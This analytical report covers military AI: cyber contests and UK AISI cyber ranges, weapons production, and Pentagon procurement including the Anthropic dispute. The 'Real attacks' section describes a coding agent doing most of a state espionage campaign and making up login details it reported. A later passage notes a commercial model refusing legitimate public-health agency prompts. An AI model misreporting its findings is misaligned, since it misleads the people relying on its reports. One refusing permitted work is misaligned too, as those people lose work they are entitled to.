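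Together, the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. The finalists also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted. A repair took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. These totals combine seven systems, so each system alone found fewer flaws. Better models explain only part of the improvement, because the final also had looser limits on computing and gave teams credit for repairing flaws that only other teams had proved.

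The finalists combined general models with older tools in very different proportions. The winner, Team Atlanta, used as many methods as it could. Trail of Bits, in second place, used language models only where traditional tools fell short and avoided the most advanced reasoning models. Theori, in third, built its system around autonomous agents. Two other teams relied on fuzzing to prove flaws and used language models mainly for supporting tasks such as writing starting inputs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* puts total spending at $359,000, of which language models accounted for $82,000, or 23%.

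In 2025, specialized tools still did much of the work, and the system that gave its agents the most freedom didn't win. But every finalist used language models, so the contest doesn't show how many flaws the specialized tools would have found alone. The teams have also used their mixed systems outside the contest, finding 83 flaws in more than 30 other projects by March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

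### The 2026 tests

AISI uses two kinds of test. Its narrow tasks each require one skill, such as working out what a program does without its source code. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks where a model must plan and complete a whole attack. The hardest narrow tasks usually need someone with more than ten years' experience, and no model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

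The ranges are a better test of whether a model can replace a team. One of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

| Range | Defenses | Full solutions |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Weak | Mythos Preview 6 of 10, GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Weak | Mythos Preview 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | Strong, with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12, GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11, GPT-5.6 Sol none |

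The Mythos results come from a later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested after its first report. AISI has not published a Zero Energy score for any Anthropic model.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the security company SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 per run, and its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would manage them only about 5% of the time.

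The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards against misuse. The lack of a security team probably matters most for military purposes, since alert staff would have plenty of time during 15 hours of probing to notice and disconnect machines.

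AISI didn't run a specialized system on Zero Energy for comparison. It did observe the models testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier ranges. Losing the general model would therefore probably hurt an attacker more than losing some of the tools, because the model might be able to write replacements, while an attacker with only the tools would need a skilled person to choose among them.

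Tests on real software support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, including some that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed. Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software after the company gave them early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Some skeptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes their point that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but it also means two companies had reached this level by the spring.

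### Real attacks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported the best-known case of a state using a coding agent for espionage. It said a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, with people making a few important decisions. The agent also made up some of the login details it reported finding. Anthropic published few technical details, so outsiders could check little of this account.

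More recent attacks have mostly used known weaknesses. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the attackers' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The attackers gained speed, scale and lower costs, often by using cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A frontier model may therefore add little to what a cheaper one can do against a badly maintained network.

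### Why code suits general models

Maven's detectors failed in snow because their developers had trained them on pictures of other places. Software varies much less between countries than terrain does. Military networks run software written in the same languages as the millions of civilian projects from which a model learns programming, and they often run the same programs.

Success is also easier to check in cyber operations. Pruet and colleagues go too far when they conclude from recent AI history that deep learning will solve any problem whose success people can measure, given enough data and computing power, but cyber operations fit that description well. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 possible flaws and only 20 are real. An expert who needed an hour to check each one would spend about six months of full-time work on the list. Software can instead test each suggestion and keep those that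 cause a crash, so even a model that is wrong 98% of the time can be useful. Nobody can check 1,000 suspected missile launchers this easily. Developers can also use the same automatic tests to train the next model.

Some military cyber work lacks these advantages. An attacker may not have a copy of an enemy's air-defense radar software to practice on. A program can confirm that it has crashed a server, but it can't easily confirm that the crash will keep a radar crew blind for the 20 minutes a strike needs.

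### Exempting commercial software

A limit that allowed only specialized AI would need a rule for software work, because armed forces depend on commercial programs whose suppliers already use general models to write and repair them. If the limit exempted this work, a company could use a frontier model to find and fix a flaw in a web browser. But if a military learned of the flaw before the fix reached users, the company would already have done the first part of an attack by finding it. The exemption would therefore preserve much of the offensive value that the limit was meant to remove.

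Without an exemption, armed forces would lose a good way to secure their own systems while criminals kept their tools. AISI used general models to find configuration errors in its own cloud systems and says that fixing them made those systems materially more resilient. Restrictions can also hinder defenders by accident. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a breach with the Chinese model GLM-5.2 after safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests.

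Governments could instead let general models test and repair their own countries' software but forbid their use inside other countries' networks. That policy would cover the kind of work the models did in Zero Energy. But it would limit what militaries do with general AI and would no longer keep their AI specialized.

### A million programmers

Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, gave senators an example of what a sudden lead might look like. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI lab announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. He thought such a model might enable a "splendid first cyber strike", which would leave the enemy unable to retaliate with cyberattacks.

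A million programmers searching one system for flaws would find few more than a much smaller group would. Suppose each has a 1% chance of finding any particular flaw in a month. Then 500 of them would find 99% of the flaws in that time, and the other 999,500 would add almost nothing. The million would be more useful spread across 2,000 systems, with 500 assigned to each.

A splendid strike also has to succeed almost everywhere. If the enemy has 20 separate cyber units and the attacker has a 90% chance of disabling each, the chance of disabling all 20 is only 12%. That chance would be higher if the units shared a flaw, and lower if some kept their tools on disconnected machines. Even complete success would leave the enemy with its missiles and, in some cases, nuclear weapons.

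AI that finds flaws may favor defenders because no attacker can use a flaw once it is repaired. Suppose a system has 50 flaws and an attacker has an even chance of finding each one that remains. If defenders repair 90% of them at random, the attacker still has about a 97% chance of finding at least one. If they repair all but one, the chance drops to 50%. AI that finds most of the flaws may therefore give defenders little protection at first and much more later, provided that new code doesn't add flaws as fast as defenders remove old ones.

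Defenders have started quickly. The Linux kernel project, whose code runs on most servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, according to the NCSC's chief (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). But Dave Chismon, another NCSC official, thinks AI currently favors attackers because defenders can't use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). For example, an attacker can risk crashing a hospital's computers, while the hospital has to test a repair before installing it.

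A published fix can even help attackers until it is installed, because it shows where the flaw was. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to study fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. Military equipment could be exposed for longer. If a radar receives software updates every 90 days, a new fix waits an average of 45 days to be installed.

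### A lead of six months

How long a state could keep a cyber advantage depends on how quickly others get similar models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimated that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The two groups used different tests and models, so the figures don't show that the gap has widened again.

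Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models makes it pointless to debate who should have access to the best closed models. That goes too far, because a six-month lead gives defenders time to find and repair many flaws before attackers' weaker models can find them. It also gives a government time to secretly collect flaws and use them in a surprise attack.

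A lag measured in months can also hide a large difference in what models can do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and GPT-6 Astra solved it in every completed run. If a rival's best model falls just short of such a threshold, a six-month lead could mean that one state can routinely break into well-secured networks and the other can't do it at all. The estimates compare only models that outsiders can test, so a government with access to an unreleased model might be further ahead. But Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a technology well has mattered more than inventing it first, and a rival that is six months behind has time to catch up unless the leader uses its lead to gain a more lasting advantage.

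## Can AI speed up weapons research and wartime production?

A state with a six-month lead in AI might try to make the lead last by using its AI to design better weapons and produce more of them. This route to military advantage is indirect because the AI changes which weapons a country has, and how many, rather than how well it fights with its existing ones. It is also slower, since new weapons have to be developed, tested and manufactured before they affect a war.

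### Why faster design saves so little time

Suppose a new missile takes 10 years from first sketch to full deliveries, and design takes 2 of them. If AI makes design ten times as fast, design takes 0.2 years and the program still takes 8.2 years.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific progress. If AI makes a fraction f of the work S times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

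1 / (1 − f + f/S)

For the missile, f is 0.2 and S is 10, so the factor is 1.22. Even instant design would raise it only to 1.25. Cutting the other eight years by 22.5% would save as much time as speeding up design tenfold. The table gives an invented but plausible breakdown of those eight years.

| Stage | Years without AI | Faster design only | Modest gains in later stages too |
|---|---|---|---|
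| Design | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Testing and certification | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Tooling and factory preparation | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| First production and deliveries | 3 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 10 | 8.2 | 6.2 |

The formula leaves some things out. Duraisamy notes that the proportions could change once AI crosses some threshold of ability. A better design can also shorten later stages, for example by replacing a part that only one supplier can forge with one that several can print. A team could use the time it saves to try ten designs instead of one, which might produce a better missile in the same 10 years.

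### Surrogates, proteins and reasoning models

Much of the AI in weapons research is specialized. One common type is the simulation surrogate, a model that imitates a slow physics simulation. Suppose a heat-flow simulation takes 10 hours on a supercomputer, and engineers want to compare 10,000 shapes. Simulating them all would take 100,000 hours. Instead, the engineers can simulate 500 shapes, train a neural network to predict the results, and use it to screen the rest in seconds. They then run the full simulation on the best 20, for a total of about 5,200 hours, or 95% less. But the surrogate is reliable only for shapes similar to the 500 it was trained on, and it reproduces any error in the original simulation.

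Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, has models that predict the energy and forces of atoms from their positions alone, which lets researchers explore many more materials. A larger materials model predicts how and when a material will fail, though the laboratory calls those results preliminary.

The laboratories began using general models for classified work more recently. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was running on Venado, a classified supercomputer that the weapons laboratories share. Los Alamos says that after a year, the laboratories reported using such models more. The increase suggests that scientists find the models helpful, but it doesn't measure how much faster their research goes.

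Biology offers a more direct comparison of general and specialized models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports lab tests of proteins that general models designed by reasoning and writing code. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to five targets. Specialized models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test.

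Of GPT-6.2's 322 candidate designs, 35 (10.9%) attached to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized design model, reported 19%, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a Chinese news report. If each design succeeded independently at its model's reported rate, a lab would have to test about 20 of GPT-6.2's designs for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with about 11 of RFdiffusion's. This comparison is rough because the two rates come from separate experiments.

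The second experiment was easier because it started from antibodies and similar proteins that already worked. The models redesigned parts of them, and about two thirds or more of the new versions attached to their targets. On a computer benchmark, OpenAI's newest internal model met the design requirements 43.7% of the time, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. 凤凰网 notes that lab tests have not yet confirmed the benchmark result.

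General models have therefore come close to RFdiffusion, a well-known specialized model, in a field where specialized models were far ahead. But RFdiffusion dates from 2023, and newer specialized models may do better. If the lab in the first experiment had removed the general model, it could have used RFdiffusion to design the shapes, but if it had also removed the specialized models, it would have had to replace those too. Proteins aren't weapons, but researchers search for alloys and battery materials in much the same way, by proposing candidates, simulating them and testing the best.

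### The Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads, wants to use general agents and specialized models together. It leads the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. That means growth of about 7% a year. Seven of the program's 26 challenges are about nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*.

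The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* describes a system in which AI agents would use surrogate models and detailed computer models of factories to improve a weapon's design and manufacture together. The handoff from the organizations that design nuclear weapons to those that produce them is now slow and causes rework. Other agents would invent and test methods for purifying plutonium and pass the best ones to scientists. The department hopes this would cut development time from months to days.

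The department also wants language models and agents to read safety rules, draft analyses and prepare work plans at hazardous facilities, which may matter as much as faster design. It aims to cut planning and documentation time by more than half. If this paperwork delayed the 10-year missile program by a year, halving the delay would save six months, over a quarter of what tenfold faster design saves. General models are well suited to this work because it is mostly reading and writing.

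These are goals, and the program is at an early stage. Its first-year total was 297 projects, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (October 2026). Around 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support, according to Wilkinson's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (2026). Darío Gil, who runs the program, told Wilkinson that a lack of money limits its impact and that preparing old datasets for AI still takes a huge effort. Both houses of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office.

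Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, told Scientific American that AI is "just another way of doing computers". On that view, Genesis continues a long history of using computers to design weapons. It could still speed up weapons design considerably if the agents do what the department hopes.

### A test vehicle in five months

The program's first concrete product is Aires Tide, an 11-foot-tall, cone-shaped vehicle. Engineers would use it to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon experiences on the way to its target. NNSA (2026), the Energy Department agency in charge of nuclear weapons, says the project was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing.

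Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives the same cost figure but says researchers designed, built and tested several vehicles in five months instead of about two years. That is about 4.8 times as fast, so the two speed claims probably cover different work or use different baselines. Neither announcement gives the underlying costs, and both come from organizations that worked on the vehicle.

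In SIGNAL Media's *Turning the Tide in AI Mechanical Engineering*, Daniel Turner, who led the work at Sandia, said the team connected an AI model to its existing simulation tools. When an engineer asked for, say, a structure that holds the payload in place without overheating, the AI ran simulations, compared the results and offered several options. The team's tools included a version of OpenAI's model and El Capitan, a supercomputer that simulated heat flow and vibration.

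The general model therefore saved engineers the work of setting up and running simulations, while the physics software did the calculations. The team could instead have written ordinary optimization software to run the simulator repeatedly, but setting it up for each new part would have taken more of their time. The finished design, like code that a model has written, stays the same if the model is removed, so a rule allowing only specialized AI in fielded weapons would not restrict this kind of help.

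3D printing also accounts for some of the savings. The printer made seven nested pieces of the body at once, in less than six days. An engineer at Los Alamos National Laboratory credited 3D printing with making a titanium test vehicle for a separate rocket launch quickly and cheaply. Turner also told SIGNAL Media that one of the hardest parts of Aires Tide was sharing design files among the laboratories, a problem similar to the Pentagon's difficulties with CJADC2.

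The vehicle shows what AI can do for a prototype, and Sandia National Laboratories says it is a concept demonstrator, not for production. In the May 2026 flight tests, a balloon dropped smaller versions from 32,000 feet, where conditions are much gentler than those a warhead meets returning from space. A weapon would need many more tests and a production line that could make identical copies for years.

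### Testing, tooling, explosives and labor

AI could shorten testing by helping engineers choose the most informative tests and by predicting some results, but it can't replace all tests because the predictions need real data. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sounding rocket test helps design components for new weapon system* describes a rocket flight that measured forces engineers had previously estimated for their models. Faster design might even lengthen the queue at a test range. If engineers produced ten times as many designs but the range could fly only one a month, most would have to wait.

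Tooling means the molds, fixtures and machine programs that a factory needs for a particular product. A coding agent could write machine programs, and a 3D printer could make some fixtures, but a factory may still wait months for a large press. Filling artillery shells can also slow production, because many use melted explosive that has to cool slowly so that it doesn't crack. A specialized vision model could look for cracks in X-rays of the finished shells, but it couldn't make the explosive cool faster.

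Suppose a country can make 40,000 shell bodies, fill 20,000 shells and make 30,000 fuzes a month, so it can finish only 20,000 shells. Using AI to double the output of bodies would not change that total, but using it to raise filling capacity by half would increase the total to 30,000. Any further increase would require more fuzes. Public figures on what AI has saved in munitions factories are scarce, but the US Navy has published some for submarines.

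In December 2025 the U.S. Navy announced Ship OS, a $448 million effort with Palantir to improve shipbuilding. The Navy says that in a pilot at General Dynamics Electric Boat, which builds submarines, planning a schedule went from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. At Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, reviews of materials went from weeks to under an hour.

The planning took only about four weeks of one person's time, and a submarine takes years to build, so the main benefit may be that planners can reschedule whenever a part is late. If a section of hull needs nine months of other work and a valve that takes 12 months to arrive, even a perfect schedule takes 12 months. Getting the valve in 10 months would save two months, but getting it in six would save only three, because the other work still takes nine.

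Palantir's payments for its Navy shipbuilding work depend on measurable results, such as cutting valve delivery times from 12 months to 10, according to Ground News' *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*. That target, a 17% cut, is a more useful guide to what AI might do for production than the 960-fold gain in planning. The two-year program has to prove its value before companies take over the cost of maintaining the software, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The program's managers hope to take months off the submarine timetable, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Hires Palantir to Reorganize Shipbuilding Supply Chain With AI*.

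Specialized software can probably provide most of these gains, because scheduling is an optimization problem and much of the remaining work is connecting suppliers' data. A general model might help a new welder understand a drawing or find an old repair record, which would save an experienced worker some time. But the new welder would still need practice, and the shipyard would still need enough welders.

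### Supplying a long war

Military logistics already relies on specialized software to forecast demand, route trucks and decide how many spare parts to keep. A general model could add information from contracts, emails and delivery notices, and might reveal that three missile programs depend on the same small factory. But someone would first have to obtain those records, and suppliers may not want to share them.

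Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, saw a wider problem behind the doubts about sustaining the pace of strikes in Iran. Harper reports that in September 2026 Stanley considered the military very good at using AI tactically but not at connecting its supply data, from early suppliers through procurement to the front. Stanley said the Pentagon had underestimated the length of past wars, and wants to know what it should do today to prepare for a fight lasting 90, 120 or 180 days.

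Such preparations help far more if they are made well before a war. Suppose a force has 10,000 missiles, fires 200 a day and receives 10 new ones a day. It will run out in about 53 days. If AI doubled production on the day the war began, the missiles would last only three days longer. If AI had doubled production a year earlier, the force would start with 3,650 extra missiles, and its supply would last about 76 days.

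Better use of existing missiles can help immediately. If software that matches weapons to targets cut missile use from 200 a day to 160 with the same effect, the original stock would last 67 days with no increase in production. Conventional weapon-target assignment software could do this without a general model. But faster targeting can also use up missiles sooner, because commanders find more targets worth striking.

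### A century of science in ten years?

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI see scientific progress as one of the most important sources of major change in military power. They list coatings that hide aircraft from radar and batteries that keep drones in the air longer as possible advances. In their main example, AI speeds up research on undersea sensors tenfold from 2030. By 2040 the field has made a century's progress, while the US Navy is still receiving submarines it planned long before.

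Pruet and colleagues also argue that governments are gaining access to a research tool funded by private investment comparable to their own military research spending. In the United States, private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the Pentagon's budget for research, development and testing was about $140 billion in 2025. They acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it.

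Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI can't speed up limits how fast research can go. For research to go ten times as fast, AI has to speed up at least 90% of the work, even if it does its share instantly. If experiments and building equipment take up 30% of the time and AI can't shorten them, research can go at most 3.3 times as fast. Robotic laboratories, which the Genesis Mission plans to build, could raise that limit, but they would have to speed up most of the experiments.

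Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) doubt that AI will necessarily speed up science. In *Could AI slow science?*, they argue that scientists can produce more papers without making much more progress in understanding the world. AI that makes good predictions from a wrong theory could even delay progress, because researchers would have less reason to look for a better theory.

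A study discussed in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* gives this some support. Scientists who used AI published more papers and won promotion sooner, but AI-assisted research covered a smaller set of questions. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause, and they reflect how scientists used earlier tools more than what current agents can do.

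The objection applies less to weapons engineering than to basic discovery. An engineer can design a lighter bracket without a new theory of metals, and a test soon shows whether it breaks. A scientist looking for a new way to detect submarines can't find out as quickly whether an idea is wrong. OpenAI's larger claims depend on discoveries of this second kind.

Military organizations can also be slow to use what scientists discover. Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. If AI produced a design for a better sensor in 2031 and the Navy needed eight years to test, buy and install it, the sensor would enter service in 2039. A rival that got its design in 2033 but needed only five years for those steps would have its sensor in service a year earlier.

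## What AI has the Pentagon bought since Project Maven?

Since 2017, the Pentagon has gone from buying software that labels drone video to offering general AI models to millions of people. It has also asked for far more money for drones than for either kind of software. Its purchases are a useful check on its claims about AI, because money spent on one system can't go to another. They are an imperfect check because officials may also buy a product because Congress favors it or a supplier offers a good price.

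### Maven becomes permanent

Google was an early partner in Project Maven but left in 2018 after its employees protested military AI work. Palantir stepped in shortly afterward, according to CSIS. Palantir's main business is combining data from different sources, which became more important as Maven grew from a labeling project into a command system.

In 2022 the Pentagon began splitting Maven between its AI office and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon's Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reports that Congress delayed the move by failing to pass a full budget on time. Stopgap funding kept spending level and provided no money for the transfer.

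DefenseScoop's *DOD components face 'aggressive' timeline for Maven Smart System transition* reports that Palantir's first contract for Maven Smart System, in May 2024, was worth up to $480 million over five years and initially covered five US commands. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to nearly $1.3 billion. On March 9, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make the system a program of record by the end of September. Programs of record are formally approved in the Pentagon's budget, so their funding is more stable.

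Probasco, who had studied Maven in army exercises, told DefenseScoop that the schedule felt aggressive for a program that had grown so fast, but that Maven was growing because people liked it. A former senior defense official suspected that the rush had left security flaws.

Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and Palantir claims that the number has doubled every six months for more than two years. At that rate, Maven would have had about 127,000 users by September 2026, when Harper reported more than 100,000. Palantir's claim is at least roughly right, but the number of users doesn't show how much each one relies on the software. It also combines use of Maven's specialized vision models with use of its language models, because the Pentagon buys them as parts of one platform.

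### General models for three million people

In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. The contracts covered language models, agents and cloud computing, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

That December, the Pentagon announced GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial models for unclassified work. Google's Gemini was the first model on it. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok followed on August 31, 2026. The military version of ChatGPT is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration, including filling out travel forms. The Pentagon intends GenAI.mil for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors,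 but not all of them necessarily use it.

Two officials described the tools very differently to Vincent in September. One had told staff to run all their work through AI at least once before bringing it in, partly to force them to learn. The other paid for Claude at home and claimed to get as much done with it in 20 minutes as in four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this official couldn't connect other programs to the models, build agents or use AI inside an email inbox. Access may vary, since a Pentagon team trained sailors at Pearl Harbor in July to build agents.

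The official's factor of 12 is one person's estimate about office work. If it is roughly right, the Pentagon is losing much of the value of general models because of how it has connected them. A chatbot can draft a reply to a message someone pastes into it, while an agent with access to the inbox could find the message, check the attached schedule and have a reply ready for approval.

Connecting models to classified networks is harder still. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has said that officials couldn't simply turn on another model because integrating with these networks takes a lot of work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to be cleared for top secret work. In May 2026 the Pentagon reached agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. They included OpenAI and Google, but also Nvidia, Oracle and Amazon Web Services, which are better known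 for chips and cloud computing than for frontier models. This suggests that the Pentagon was short of both models and secure places to run them.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the May agreements because the two disagreed over how the Pentagon could use Claude. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the best account of the facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

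In fall 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that required an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would then have broken a rule meant for every supplier.

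Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A promise to obey the law would therefore still allow some of the uses Anthropic feared.

The Pentagon held that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the military uses its tools. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, the Pentagon's objection is serious, because a missile attack could be over before the company responded. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government or refuse its business, but objects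 to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

In practice, Anthropic had little control over how the Pentagon used Claude. The restrictions existed only in the contract. The company couldn't change or shut down a model after delivery, and it couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, so it might never have found out if officers had used Claude in a forbidden way.

A model's training can still make it refuse a user's requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to help fix the problem. A refusal during a battle would be much worse, but the Pentagon tests each model before using it, and its version of Claude was different from the commercial one.

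On February 24 Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept all lawful uses of it. If they refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, with a six-month phaseout for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth announced the designation the same day and barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

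The Pentagon chose to lose Claude, a model that its own secretary had praised, rather than accept a supplier's limits on it. None of this proves that the Pentagon planned to let Claude fire weapons, since a buyer may want a right that it doesn't expect to use.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on August 27. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Lin found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition and that the government had unlawfully punished it for criticizing official policy. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and was arguing mainly that it couldn't trust the company. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

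The federal appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the other designation 2–1 on September 25, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that an overly constrained model would shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. It also rejected the claim of retaliation.

Both rulings can stand because the cases involve different laws. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the order that stopped contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

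In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it would agree to a rehearing. A related case in another appeals court was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Wilczynski, Farrell and Hefter, 2026).

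Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two of the Washington judges worried at the May hearing that Claude was unpredictable and a "black box". That worry applies equally to ChatGPT and Grok. If it is justified, it is a reason to test all general models harder or keep them out of critical roles, rather than to prefer one supplier.

### Replacing Claude

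Some units dropped Claude almost at once. Rozouvan and Barton report in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs* that the Marine Corps had decided by March 20 not to use it in Maven. The rest of the Pentagon took longer. On September 10 Michael told reporters that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had switched "months ago". His claim about Maven conflicts with the BBC's account, which gives Claude's presence in Maven as one reason for the delay.

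Michael also said that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He was a leading figure in the dispute and gave no test results, so this is weak evidence about which model is best. The switch is better evidence that frontier models can replace one another in this work, though switching takes months of effort. Michael now wants several models available at all times because the leading company changes so often.

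The government remained interested in Anthropic's models after the ban. Lin's ruling describes continuing talks about Mythos, the company's model with strong cyber abilities, and cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

### The Super Intelligence Office

In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official correspondence, reports, websites and job titles, so the Pentagon's AI office, which runs Maven, became the Super Intelligence Office. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for hypothetical systems that exceed human abilities, but Vincent points out that the new name doesn't reflect a technical milestone or change existing AI regulations. Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said its programs would continue uninterrupted.

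The office became less open. Its new website names only Stanley and a deputy, and in November Pentagon spokespeople wouldn't confirm who was running Maven. An unnamed source said the Army colonel in charge had left the post and several other senior jobs were empty. If Maven recommended a bad target, outsiders would now find it harder to learn who was responsible for the software.

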